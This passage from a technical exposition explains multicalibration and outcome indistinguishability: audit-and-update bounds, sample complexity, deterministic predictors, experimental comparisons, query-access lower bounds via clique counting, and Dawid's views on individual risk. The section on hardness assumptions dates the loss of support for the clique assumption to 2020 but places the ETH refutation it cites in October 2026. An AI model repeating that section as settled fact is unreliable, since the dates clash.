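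The mean squared distance is at most 1 at the start and never negative, so there are at most $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, or 100 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. If we start from the constant 1/2, the initial distance is at most 1/4 and 25 rounds are enough. Dwork and colleagues use a step of half the advantage instead of $\varepsilon$, which guarantees a decrease of $3\varepsilon^2/4$ per round and gives a bound of the same order.

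Some predictions may move the wrong way in a given round. The proof only requires the update to point towards $p^*$ on average, which a large advantage guarantees.

Expected squared error is the distance to $p^*$ plus noise that no predictor can remove, so each update lowers the squared error by the same amount as the distance. One can therefore improve an existing model by starting the updates from it. Collina and colleagues call this a "do-no-harm" guarantee, and it holds when the estimates of $\Delta_A$ are accurate. With too little data, an apparent advantage may be a coincidence, and an update based on it can make the predictions worse.

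### The size of the finished predictor

We can measure the complexity of a predictor by the number of logic gates in a circuit that computes it. Suppose each test has a circuit with at most $s$ gates. An update needs $\delta_A(x)$, so we add two copies of the test's circuit, one for each outcome. If the test also uses the prediction, we connect the current predictor's output to both copies. A few more gates multiply by the step size, add the result to the old prediction and clip it. Dwork and colleagues assume that these operations need no more than $s$ gates, which makes at most $3s$ new gates per round. After $O(1/\varepsilon^2)$ rounds the circuit has size

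$$O(s/\varepsilon^2).$$

For tests with 1,000 gates and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the count is at most about 300,000 gates.

This bound does not depend on the complexity of the rule that generates the true outcomes. Even if that rule needs more gates than anyone could build, a predictor of this size passes all the tests. For example, if half of the cases have outcome 1 and no efficient observer can tell which half, always predicting 1/2 is enough to pass. The bound covers tests whose access to the predictor is limited to, at most, its prediction for the case in question. Tests that can query the predictor or access its code can require a far larger predictor.

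### Finding a test that succeeds

The size bound guarantees that a good predictor exists, but it doesn't limit the time needed to find one. Each round requires a search through the class, and the obvious way to search is to try every test. Suppose a patient's record has 100 yes-or-no attributes and each group is defined by four of them, such as women over 60 who smoke and live alone. A computer can check all of the roughly 63 million such groups. If a group may use any number of the attributes, each attribute can be required, excluded or ignored, which makes $3^{100}$ groups, or about $5 \times 10^{47}$.

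A faster search has to find a promising test without trying them all, which is a learning problem. In the first round every prediction is 1/2, so a test with an advantage of 0.1 yields a rule that guesses the outcome correctly 60 percent of the time, as in the example of the hidden halves. Finding the test therefore means finding such a rule. Learning theorists call this *weak agnostic learning*. It is "weak" because the rule only has to beat chance by some margin, and "agnostic" because the class may contain no rule that fits the data well. In later rounds the search looks for patterns in the errors $y^* - p(x)$ instead of the outcomes. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026) write in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* that how much computation the original algorithm needs depends largely on how hard it is to find violations.

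For a rich class, the search can be infeasible even though a successful test exists. Suppose a cipher with a secret key determines which cases have outcome 1. A small test with the key built in predicts every outcome correctly, so it has an advantage of 1/2 against the constant prediction 1/2. If the class consists of all small tests, it contains this one, and by the size bound a fairly small predictor passes the whole class. But finding this predictor from past cases would mean breaking the cipher. The practical choice is therefore a class that existing learning methods can search well, such as groups described by small decision trees.

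For these classes, ordinary regression can do the search. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon explain that a predictor has low multicalibration error if, among cases with the same prediction, replacing that prediction with a function from the class can't reduce the squared error much. An algorithm can therefore take all cases with prediction 0.3, fit a regression to their outcomes, and use its output instead of 0.3 if that lowers the squared error. Standard algorithms round the predictions to a grid in every iteration and treat each grid value separately. A fine grid leaves few cases per value, and a coarse one makes the predictions crude, so the results depend on the grid spacing, which the user has to guess.

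Globus-Harris and Livni Navon analyse an alternative that gives the regression the current prediction as an extra feature and rounds only once, at the end. The guarantee depends on which updates the regression can express. If it can add any multiple of a group's membership function to the current prediction, the result is multiaccurate. If it can also restrict this change to cases whose current prediction lies in a given interval, such as 0.3 to 0.4, the rounded result is multicalibrated. This method may not need less data than the standard one, because a more expressive regression needs more cases to fit reliably.

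### How much data it takes

Estimating the advantage of one test to within $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ past cases. Estimating the advantages of all tests in a finite class $\mathcal{A}$ at once takes about $\log|\mathcal{A}|/\varepsilon^2$, which is logarithmic in the size of the class because the chance of a bad estimate shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. The class of $3^{100}$ groups therefore requires only about six times as much data as the class of 63 million, although it is impossible to search by brute force.

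Each round's predictor depends on the data from earlier rounds, so reusing that data can give misleading estimates. Drawing a fresh sample in each of the $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds avoids this and takes about $\log|\mathcal{A}|/\varepsilon^4$ data points in total. Hu and colleagues report that Dwork and colleagues proved a bound of this order. For tests without access to the predictions, Hu and colleagues replaced $\log|\mathcal{A}|$ with the *fat-shattering dimension*, a measure of how many different patterns the tests can produce, which can be finite even when the class of tests is infinite.

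By 2026 the bound for a finite class had fallen to about $\log|\mathcal{A}|/\varepsilon^2$, which Collina and colleagues call the statistically optimal rate. With a million tests and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is roughly 1,400 cases instead of 140,000, ignoring constant factors. The method they describe uses each case once, as one round of a game. An opponent bets on the tests and shifts its bets towards those that have succeeded. The learner answers each case with a random prediction, drawn so that the opponent's expected gain is zero or less whatever the outcome. The opponent's betting scheme earns almost as much as the best single test would have, so after $T$ cases no test can have an average success much above $\sqrt{\log|\mathcal{A}|/T}$, which equals $\varepsilon$ when $T = \log|\mathcal{A}|/\varepsilon^2$. For a new case, one picks one of the $T$ rounds at random and predicts as the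 learner would have in that round.

Multicalibration needs more data because it involves a very large number of tests. The sharp results measure its error in a group $S$ by

$$\sum_v \Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[x \in S,\ p(x) = v]\,(y^* - v)\big]\Big|,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If $S$ is the whole population, this sum is the *expected calibration error* (ECE), the average absolute gap between a prediction and the outcome frequency among cases given that prediction. Unlike the definition of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, the sum gives small slices little weight.

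A sum of absolute values is the largest total one can reach by choosing a plus or minus sign for each term. Each choice of signs acts as one test. With predictions on a grid of $1/\varepsilon$ values there are $2^{1/\varepsilon}$ choices for every group in the collection $\mathcal{C}$, so $\log|\mathcal{A}|$ is about $1/\varepsilon + \log|\mathcal{C}|$. Dividing by $\varepsilon^2$ gives

$$\frac{1/\varepsilon + \log|\mathcal{C}|}{\varepsilon^2},$$

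or about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ if the number of groups is moderate. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, cite a lower bound, which they had proved with Collina and Liu, showing that no algorithm can do better except for logarithmic factors. Halving the error thus takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for a fixed finite class.

These rates assume that someone recorded the true outcomes. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) covers data with only weak labels, which give indirect or incomplete information about outcomes. In a simulation with a known labelling mechanism, the error in the estimated multicalibration measures shrank in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ cases, so quadrupling the data halved the error.

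### Randomised and deterministic predictors

The game produces a predictor that randomizes each prediction. Two patients with identical records may get different chances of survival, and an auditor who repeats a query may get a different answer. Before June 2026, every known algorithm with the $\varepsilon^{-3}$ rate had this defect. According to Noarov and Roth, the best deterministic guarantee needed about $\varepsilon^{-6}$ cases, which is a thousand times as many for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Their paper achieves the $\varepsilon^{-3}$ rate with a deterministic predictor.

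Making all the coin flips in advance and keeping the results can fail, as Noarov and Roth show with a small example. Half of the population is of type $x_1$, whose outcome is always 0, and half is of type $x_2$, whose outcome is always 1. The randomised predictor gives $x_1$ the prediction 1/3 with probability 2/3, and otherwise 2/3. It gives $x_2$ the prediction 2/3 with probability 2/3, and otherwise 1/3.

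To check calibration, imagine 18 cases, nine of each kind. On average, six of the $x_1$ cases and three of the $x_2$ cases get the prediction 1/3. The outcome is 1 for three of these nine, as predicted. The prediction 2/3 goes to three $x_1$ cases and six $x_2$ cases, and the outcome is 1 for six of the nine. The ECE is therefore zero. A deterministic version that keeps to the values 1/3 and 2/3 has four options:

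| Prediction for $x_1$ | Prediction for $x_2$ | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

In the first row, for example, everyone gets the prediction 1/3 but half of the outcomes are 1, a gap of 1/6. The randomised predictor was calibrated because each prediction went to the right mixture of the two kinds, and no deterministic choice between the two values reproduces those mixtures. A good deterministic predictor exists here (0 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$), but it uses other values.

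Advance coin flips work well if every case is rare, because the random errors of many different cases largely cancel. If a case is very common, we can estimate its outcome frequency directly. But with about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ samples, direct estimates are accurate enough only for cases that make up at least about a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the population, and advance flips are safe only for cases that make up less than about $\varepsilon^3$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, neither method covers cases with a share between 0.001 and 0.1.

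Noarov and Roth close this gap with what they call interval hints. They first use part of the data to compute a confidence interval for the outcome frequency of each case that appears repeatedly. All other cases get the whole interval from 0 to 1. They then play the game on a second part of the data, but let the learner choose only predictions in or near each case's interval. Finally, they fix the coin flips. In the example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ each appear in about half of the sample, so their intervals are narrow and close to 0 and 1, and the learner can't use 1/3 or 2/3.

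To see why this is enough, suppose a case makes up a fraction $q$ of the population and has an interval of width $r$. Fixing its coin flip adds a random error of at most about $qr$. Because the errors are independent, the size of their total depends on the sum of their squares, which is at most about the sum of $q^2r^2$ over all cases. The case appears about $qn$ times in a sample of size $n$, so $r$ is roughly $1/\sqrt{qn}$ and $q^2r^2$ is roughly $q/n$. The fractions $q$ sum to at most 1, so the sum of $q^2r^2$ is at most about $1/n$, apart from a logarithmic factor. For example, a case with $q = 0.05$ would contribute 0.0025 without a hint, but contributes about 0.00005 with a hint and 1,000 samples.

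Cases that never appeared in the data need an extra step because there may be infinitely many of them. Noarov and Roth put all possible records in order, use the records of a third sample to divide that order into cells, and use the same random number for every case in a cell. The same construction gives deterministic predictors for any finite class of tests at the rate $\log|\mathcal{A}|/\varepsilon^2$. For multicalibration, the running time is polynomial in the number of groups, which is fast for a thousand groups but too slow for $5 \times 10^{47}$, so the search problem remains.

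### Experiments on real data

Practitioners can't learn from the theory whether a model trained in the usual way needs any of these corrections. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) reports the first large comparison of ordinary training with two kinds of correction, evaluated on held-out data. The study used five tabular data sets (such as income, credit and medical records), two of text and two of images, and defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups for each, for example by race, age or education. The first kind of correction was classical recalibration, such as isotonic regression, which replaces each prediction with a non-decreasing function of itself and ignores groups. The second was multicalibration, using either the audit-and-update algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues or a family of game-based algorithms. The study ran multicalibration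 algorithms more than 40,000 times on the tabular data alone.

The following numbers are errors in the worst group, measured with a smoothed version of the ECE on a medical data set of about 11,000 people. Each multicalibration algorithm uses its best settings.

| Model | Ordinary training | Isotonic regression | Audit and update | Game-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.104 | 0.076 |
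| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.104 | 0.101 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.097 | 0.104 | 0.090 |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.155 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.155 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 | 0.155 |

Neither multicalibration algorithm gave a statistically significant improvement for the first three models, which were already well calibrated overall. The other three models improved a lot, though for naive Bayes the much simpler isotonic regression did nearly as well. The audit-and-update column has the same value in every row, and the accuracy was also the same, at 83.5 percent. This is probably because the best setting reserved all the data for the correction, which Hansen and colleagues allowed, so the base model no longer mattered. If so, the neural network's accuracy fell from 86.4 to 83.5 percent because the procedure replaced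 the network rather than correcting it.

The other tables gave similar results, except for a set of mortgage applications, where multicalibration lowered the worst-group error of even the better models by 0.03 to 0.07. On that set, the neural network's worst-group error was lowest when 40 percent of the data was held out for the correction. Its accuracy was highest with 10 percent held out, about 2 percentage points above its accuracy with 40 percent.

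The audit-and-update algorithm helped more often with images and text, where it reduced the worst-group error of neural networks in five of six experiments. The largest improvement was from 0.07 to 0.02, for a network that classified medical images. For a language model that classified comments as toxic or not, the error fell from 0.060 to 0.043, but isotonic regression reduced it to 0.032 without using any information about groups.

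The argument that bounds the number of rounds also suggests why ordinary training is often enough. If some test has an advantage above $\varepsilon$, there is an update that lowers the expected squared error by more than $\varepsilon^2$. A model flexible enough to include this update, and trained close to the lowest possible error, would already include it. A neural network can easily represent simple combinations of race, age and education, while naive Bayes can't represent most interactions between attributes. Earlier theory proves a version of this argument for neural networks that minimize their loss perfectly, but Globus-Harris and Livni Navon point out that it does not specify which smaller networks can serve as the tests.

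Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, report better results with a method they developed at Meta. It repeatedly fits an ensemble of small decision trees to the outcomes, using the previous round's prediction as an extra feature, and stops when the loss on separate validation data stops falling. Users name the relevant features but don't have to list groups. In tests on 11 public data sets, with logistic regression as the base model, the method reduced the multicalibration error over a very large collection of groups by 56.1 percent on average. Isotonic regression reduced it by 9.6 percent, and the algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reduced it by 1.4 percent and had a higher error than the base model on four data sets. On a short list of groups, which only the older algorithm received, the two methods' reductions were much closer, at 36 and 54 percent.

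These results contradict those of Hansen and colleagues less than they seem to, because Tax and colleagues measure how strong the statistical evidence of miscalibration is in the worst group, whereas Hansen and colleagues measure how large the miscalibration is. The evidence for an error of a given size grows with the square root of the number of cases, so it is about 17 times as strong in the largest data set (3.2 million people) as in the medical one (11,000). The new method removed 93 percent of the measured error on the largest data set and 2.8 percent on the medical one, where there was little evidence of miscalibration to begin with.

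Meta also compared the method live on 27 models in daily use, all of them tree ensembles with a classical recalibration step. The new version was significantly better on 24 and replaced the old one. On another platform, Tax and colleagues evaluated 120 models offline. The log loss, a proper loss, improved for 88.7 percent of them and the ECE for 86 percent. The median reduction in log loss was small, at 1.39 percent. Both measures are averages over all users, so the gains are in overall prediction and not necessarily in calibration within particular groups. For the worst-affected tenth of the models, the ECE rose by at least 7.56 percent. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the models that got worse and found that engineers had mostly made mistakes in setting up the data, such as training and testing on clearly different populations.

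## What if the testers can query the predictor or read its code?

A predictor of size $O(s/\varepsilon^2)$ can pass all tests of size $s$ that are given at most its prediction for the case being tested. Tests that can also query it on other cases, or read its code, may require a far larger predictor, because they can use it to do their calculations, and a more elaborate predictor makes them more powerful. Suppose good predictions for one kind of patient take a long calculation. A medical board with query access can invent patients of that kind and use the predictor's answers to check its predictions for another kind of patient. The board needs only one query for each answer, however long the calculation is.

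### The size of a predictor that answers queries

Dwork and colleagues let the tests in each round of the audit-and-update procedure query that round's predictor. This avoids needing the finished predictor to run the tests that are used to build it. Each update still brings the predictor closer to $p^*$ by the same amount, so the number of rounds is still $O(1/\varepsilon^2)$.

The circuit grows much faster, however. With sample access, one copy of the old predictor serves both runs of the test. A query concerns a different case, so the circuit needs another copy of the old predictor to answer it. A test with $q$ queries needs $2q$ copies for its two runs, and the update needs one more for the old prediction itself. If $s_t$ is the size after $t$ rounds,

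$$s_{t+1} \le (2q+1)\,s_t + 3s.$$

If each test has 1,000 gates and makes 10 queries, and the initial predictor has 1,000 gates, the bound is 24,000 gates after one round, 507,000 after two and about 10.7 million after three. After the 25 rounds that suffice for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it is about $10^{36}$. With sample access, 25 rounds add at most 75,000 gates. A program could store each round's rule once and call it repeatedly, but running it would take about as many steps as the circuit has gates.

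In general, the size is at most

$$s \cdot q^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}.$$

This still does not depend on how complicated $p^*$ is. For a fixed tolerance, it is also polynomial in the length of the records if $s$ and $q$ are.

A test that reads the whole code has to grow with the code. Describing a circuit of size $s$ takes about $s \log s$ bits, so Dwork and colleagues let the size of the tests depend on the length $n$ of the description. If it grows only like $\sqrt{n}$, the tests can use only a small part of a long code, and a predictor of size about $s/\varepsilon^4$ is enough. Tests that grow roughly in proportion to $n$ can run the code a few times, which makes them about as demanding as tests with queries. If the tests grow like $n^2$, the size of the predictor is roughly squared in every round, from $10^3$ to $10^6$ to $10^{12}$, and reaches about $10^{3072}$ after ten rounds. For tests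 that grow like any fixed power of $n$, the bound is

$$s^{\,2^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}},$$

which is doubly exponential in $1/\varepsilon^2$.

Dwork and Tankala (2025), in *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability*, use this theorem to show that, however complicated the outcomes are, some predictor of some size $s$ passes all tests of size $s^{100}$ with a tolerance of 0.1. They call such a predictor a *supersimulator* because it passes tests far larger than itself.

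The size of a supersimulator may depend on the outcomes, as long as it stays below a limit that does not. This is how it avoids an earlier result that seemed to rule supersimulators out. That result fixes a size first, then constructs outcomes that a somewhat larger circuit computes exactly but no circuit of the fixed size can approximate, so the larger circuit serves as a successful test. When the size can vary, a predictor that fails against the larger tests can be updated to a bigger predictor that is closer to $p^*$. This can happen only $O(1/\varepsilon^2)$ times, so one of the sizes along the way must work. The limit on size is around $d^{10^{300}}$ for records of $d$ bits, so the result matters for theory but is no help in building a predictor.

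### Why some of the growth is unavoidable

Dwork and colleagues prove that no construction can avoid this copying entirely if counting cliques is hard. A *$k$-clique* in a graph is a set of $k$ vertices with a link between every two of them, like $k$ people who all know each other.

The proof constructs a nature with $m$ equally common blocks of cases. Each case in block $i$ contains a graph with $n$ vertices and a random string. The outcome depends on the number of $i$-cliques in the graph. Since the outcome must be 0 or 1, the string selects some binary digits of this count, and the outcome is 1 if an odd number of the selected digits are 1. Anyone who can compute this bit for most strings can recover the whole count. Each case fully determines its outcome, so $p^*$ takes only the values 0 and 1.

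Each block has one test, which outputs 1 if the case belongs to the block and has the correct outcome. In the first block, the test can compute the correct outcome without querying the predictor. In a later block $i$ this would take too long, so the test queries the predictor on graphs in block $i-1$ and derives the correct outcome from its predictions. This requires two tools.

The first tool is a *downward self-reduction*, which solves a problem using answers to an easier version of it. Suppose Ann, Bob, Cem and Dee all know each other, except that Ann and Dee have never met. To count the triangles, we can count the pairs who know each other among each person's acquaintances. There is one such pair among Ann's acquaintances, two among Bob's, two among Cem's and one among Dee's. The total is six, and every triangle appears in it three times, once for each member, so there are two triangles.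 In general, let $C_i(G)$ be the number of $i$-cliques in a graph $G$, and let $G_v$ be the graph of $v$'s neighbours and the links between them. Then

$$i \cdot C_i(G) = \sum_v C_{i-1}(G_v).$$

A test that can get the counts on the right-hand side from the predictor needs only $n$ of them. Without the predictor, the test would have to break down every $G_v$ in the same way, and each further level would multiply the work by $n$.

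But a passing predictor only has to be right about most random graphs, and the graphs $G_v$ are not random. The predictor could be wrong about exactly these. A *worst-case to average-case reduction* solves this problem by deriving the answer for any given graph from the answers for a few random ones. The key is to write the count as a polynomial. Let $x_{uv}$ be 1 if $u$ and $v$ have a link and 0 otherwise. The number of triangles is the sum of $x_{uv}x_{vw}x_{uw}$ over all triples, a polynomial $P$ of degree 3. Choose a random direction $r$ and let $g(t) = P(x + tr)$, with all arithmetic modulo a suitable prime. Since $g$ has degree at most 3,

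$$P(x) = g(0) = 4g(1) - 6g(2) + 4g(3) - g(4).$$

Each of the four points on the right is completely random on its own, so a method that is right on most random inputs is probably right on all four. The entries at these points are no longer just 0 or 1, so getting back to ordinary graphs takes more steps. *The Average-Case Complexity of Counting Cliques in Erdos-Renyi Hypergraphs* (Boix-Adserà, Brennan and Bresler, 2019) describes one such sequence of steps.

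Dwork and colleagues use a reduction that Goldreich and Rothblum gave in *Counting t-cliques* (2018). It takes about $n^2$ steps and works even if the answers are wrong for a constant fraction of the random graphs. Other reductions require this fraction to shrink as the graphs grow, which the tests cannot guarantee.

### From the easiest block to the hardest

The proof sets the tolerance at $\varepsilon = 1/(100m)$ and goes through the blocks in order. On real outcomes, the test for block 1 outputs 1 whenever the case is in the block, which happens with probability $1/m$. If the predictor passes, the test outputs 1 on simulated outcomes with probability at least $0.99/m$, so at least 99 percent of the simulated outcomes in the block are correct. A prediction on the wrong side of 1/2 produces an incorrect outcome at least half the time, so at most 2 percent of the predictions in the block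 are on the wrong side. Rounding the predictions to 0 or 1 therefore gives the correct outcome for at least 98 percent of the cases in the block.

Suppose rounding works for at least 94 percent of the cases in block $i-1$. The reduction for the one-bit outcomes tolerates any error rate below 1/16, or 6.25 percent, so the test for block $i$ can use it. By repeating the reduction and taking majority votes, the test gets all the answers it needs with probability at least 99 percent. It therefore outputs 1 for at least 99 percent of the real outcomes in block $i$, and for at least 98 percent of the simulated ones if the predictor passes. Even allowing for the test's own mistakes, fewer than 3 percent of the simulated outcomes are wrong. So fewer than 6 percent of the predictions are on the wrong side of 1/2, which means that rounding also works for at least 94 percent of the cases in block $i$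 and the errors don't build up from block to block.

The rounded predictions in the last block are therefore correct in at least 94 percent of cases. Combined with the reduction, the predictor could be used to count $m$-cliques in any graph, so it cannot be much faster than the best algorithm for that problem. Yet each test takes only about $n^3$ steps and $n$ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors.

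### The two hardness assumptions

Suppose that counting $k$-cliques takes at least $n^{\alpha k}$ steps for some constant $\alpha > 0$. Then with $k$ blocks and a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 1/(100k)$, a passing predictor also needs about $n^{\alpha k}$ steps. This exponent grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, while the exponent in the upper bound grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^2$. Despite this gap, the lower bound rules out any fixed polynomial in the test size $s$ and $1/\varepsilon$, such as the $O(s/\varepsilon^2)$ that suffices with sample access.

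Under a sharper conjecture, counting $3k$-cliques takes about $n^{\omega k}$ steps, where $\omega$ is the exponent of matrix multiplication. OpenAI has since proved that $\omega$ is exactly 9/4, as Aaronson reported in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), so counting 12-cliques would take about $n^9$ steps. For graphs with 1,000 vertices, ignoring constants and logarithms, a predictor would then need $10^{27}$ steps to pass tests that take $10^9$ steps. If tests of the same size had only sample access, about $10^{15}$ steps would be enough.

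The theorem is still valid, but one of the main reasons to believe its clique assumption has been lost since 2020. Dwork and colleagues supported the assumption with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying many short logical conditions at once. An algorithm that finds $k$-cliques in $n^{o(k)}$ steps would refute the hypothesis. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it by another route in October 2026. This does not by itself give a fast way to count cliques, because a fast clique algorithm is known to give a fast 3-SAT algorithm, but the reverse is not known. A fast counting algorithm would also refute a weaker hypothesis about the number of solutions to 3-SAT problems, which could be true even if the original is false.

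Dwork and colleagues prove another lower bound from a milder assumption, BPP ≠ PSPACE. BPP is the class of problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and PSPACE is the class that an algorithm can solve with polynomial memory and no limit on time. The proof has the same structure, but replaces clique counting with a PSPACE problem that has both kinds of reduction.

| | Clique counting | BPP ≠ PSPACE |
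|---|---|---|
| Number of tests | $k$, a constant | polynomial in the record length |
| Tolerance | $1/(100k)$, a constant | shrinks as records get longer |
| Drawing a case | about $n^2$ steps | polynomial time |
| Computing its outcome | polynomial time for fixed $k$ | exponential time |
| Time a passing predictor needs | about $n^{\alpha k}$ | more than any polynomial |

With a constant tolerance, $s \cdot q^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ is polynomial, so a result like the one in the last column is impossible for circuits. The clique result is also more realistic about nature, since an ordinary program could generate both the cases and the outcomes. In the result that assumes BPP ≠ PSPACE, only the cases are easy to generate.

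### Should auditors get query access?

Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors of risk scores, such as those courts use, should at least be able to query the algorithm. Their theorems support this for auditors who can run tests up to a certain size. If the auditors see only past predictions, some predictor not much larger than the tests passes all of them, however complicated the truth is. If they can also query the predictor, there are situations in which every predictor of that size fails. In those situations, auditors with the same computing power cannot make up for the lack of queries by analysing past predictions more cleverly.

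But the theorems only prove that such situations exist, and the proofs construct them from problems like clique counting. Nobody has shown that reoffending or survival depends on a person's record in this layered way. Queries add nothing if, for example, every outcome is a fair coin flip, because the constant prediction 1/2 is correct and passes at every level. Real auditors would probably use queries for other purposes, such as changing a defendant's age to see whether the score moves, or examining a group with few past cases. These are good reasons to grant query access, but they don't depend on the theorems.

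*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues on practical grounds that auditors of AI systems need at least query access, meaning they can submit inputs and see outputs. This gives them evidence about the actual system and lets them examine its behaviour in advance. The same tests still work when a developer changes the system's design. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Bucknall and Chan (2024) argue that auditors need more than this. Auditors who can inspect a model's internal workings can attack it more effectively and interpret it more thoroughly, they argue, and documents about its development help them design better tests.

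The lower bounds also apply to auditors who have the code, but they do not settle this disagreement. They do not show that reading the code reveals failures that queries would miss, and they do not help a legislator weigh a developer's trade secrets against an auditor's need for access.

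## Does passing the tests make the probability of a single case correct?

Auditors can learn a good deal about a program's predictions for groups of patients, but passing the tests doesn't make the probability for a single patient correct. Suppose the program gives a woman a 0.7 chance of surviving five years. No past patient had the same record, and her own outcome can refute only a prediction of 0 or 1, so it is unclear what would make 0.7 correct.

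### Two routes to an individual risk

*On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) examines two ways to give such a number meaning. The first starts from frequencies in groups. The actress Angelina Jolie wrote in 2013 that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87 percent. The figure apparently came from a genetics company's website, which gave a risk of up to 87 percent by age 70 for people with a mutation in one of two genes. That figure described a group, and Dawid asks whether Jolie was right to treat it as her own risk.

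That step is safe if nothing relevant distinguishes the individual from the rest of the group, or at least nothing we know of. Neither condition is realistic in Dawid's example of Sam, who wants to know his risk of dying in the next 12 months, because we know too much about him. We can pick a few attributes, such as age, sex and smoking, and use the death rate among people who share them with Sam, but other attributes would give a different rate. This is the same reference class problem that arose for tomorrow's weather. Hans Reichenbach described it in 1949.

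More data can make the problem worse. Suppose a student, Karl, is about to take a statistics exam. He has failed 10 percent of his other exams, and 40 percent of the other students fail statistics. Each figure is a reasonable estimate of Karl's risk of failing if we know nothing else. With the full table of students' exam results, we could judge both Karl's ability and the difficulty of the exam, but Dawid notes that it is far from obvious how to combine them into one risk.

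Dawid uses "deep" risk to mean the hypothetical limit that the rate would approach as we match people on more and more attributes. He sees no clear reason why this limit should exist. Evidence for it would be hard to collect, because the matching group shrinks until only Sam is left. Even for a coin toss, enough detail about the thumb, the coin and the air might determine the result, and the deep risk would then be 0 or 1.

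The second route starts with forecasts for individual cases and checks them against frequencies. Dawid calls forecasts valid if they use only the information permitted for each case and match the outcome frequency on every subsequence of cases that can be selected with that information, such as all Tuesdays after two rainy days. Any two sets of valid forecasts must then approach each other. If one forecaster's probability of rain exceeded the other's by more than 0.1 on infinitely many days, those days would form a subsequence that can be selected with the permitted information. The frequency of rain on them would have to match both forecasters' averages, which is impossible because the averages differ by more than 0.1.

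This result determines the forecasts only in the limit, so we can change the forecasts for any finite number of people, possibly including Sam, without affecting validity. No forecasting system can guarantee validity for all possible outcomes. Which forecasts are valid also depends on the information available. If all we know about an offender is which of nine categories a risk scale puts him in, the valid forecast is the reoffending rate in his category. With more information, the forecasts spread out around that rate, but their average stays the same.

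Dawid concludes that objective individual risks do not exist. He suggests that someone assessing a prisoner for parole should state a personal probability based on everything they know. Other people can have limited confidence in that probability if the assessor's earlier forecasts have passed suitable tests.

Höltgen goes further and argues that the reference class problem is not really a problem. It arises for theories in which each event has one true probability, but Höltgen thinks people construct probabilities. On this view, no number is the true one, but Sam's insurer still has to choose a number.

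### Refuting a model

Outcome indistinguishability resembles Dawid's second route, but it uses finite data and a stated class of tests instead of every selectable subsequence. If a predictor passes the tests, Dwork and colleagues describe it as a hypothesis that those tests cannot falsify by observation. If the class contains all efficient tests, even a scientist who doubts that any simple model could describe nature cannot efficiently falsify the predictor by observation.

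The comparison with falsification works well for failures, because if a test has a real advantage, the predictor is not the Bayes predictor. A pass means less than it would for a theory in physics, because the builders of an OI predictor repair it until it passes those tests. A physical theory gains credit by predicting things that nobody fitted it to. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that their method can produce an incorrect model whose faults no efficient inspection can detect, such as one that always predicts 1/2 when a hidden rule fixes every outcome.

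Two models can also both pass the tests and still disagree about a single case. Gopalan and Hu mention that one calibrated predictor may give a 60 percent chance of rain for a day and another only 30 percent for the same day. The following example has 400 days, 100 of each of four kinds. One forecaster looks only at the season and the other only at the wind.

| Kind of day | Rainy days out of 100 | Forecast from season | Forecast from wind |
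|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn, east wind | 45 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Autumn, west wind | 75 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Spring, east wind | 15 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Spring, west wind | 45 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

It rains on 120 of the 200 autumn days and 60 of the 200 spring days, so the first forecaster is perfectly calibrated. The second is too, because it rains on 60 of the 200 days with an east wind and 120 of the 200 with a west wind. Their squared errors are equal, because each forecast differs from the frequency of rain by 0.15 for every combination of season and wind. On an autumn day with an east wind, the first forecaster says 0.6 and the second says 0.3, while the frequency for such days is 0.45. A test that outputs 1 on rainy autumn days with an east wind has an advantage of 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375 against either forecaster, but tests that use only the forecast and the outcome have no advantage.

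### Comparing the predictions themselves

A more direct requirement is that the predictions themselves look like those of $p^*$, which Dwork and colleagues call *prediction indistinguishability*. The outcome is now always the real one, and a test must distinguish $(x, y^*, p^*(x))$ from $(x, y^*, p(x))$.

They show with a very simple test that this asks too much. Given an outcome $y$ and a prediction $v$, the test outputs 0 with probability $|y - v|$ and otherwise 1. If the true probability is $q$, it outputs 0 with probability $q(1-v) + (1-q)v$. For the true prediction $v = q$ this is $2q(1-q)$. The difference is

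$$q(1-v) + (1-q)v - 2q(1-q) = (q - v)(2q - 1).$$

If $q$ is 0 or 1, this equals $|q - v|$. So when nature is deterministic, the advantage of this test is the average distance between $p$ and $p^*$. Dwork and colleagues prove that passing the test also forces $p$ to be close to $p^*$ when nearly all the true probabilities are close to 0 or 1. The test is useless at $q = 1/2$ because the difference is zero for every $v$.

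Squared error removes this restriction. Let the test output 0 with probability $(y - v)^2$ instead. By the earlier decomposition of squared error, the noise cancels and the advantage is exactly

$$\mathbb{E}[(p(x) - p^*(x))^2],$$

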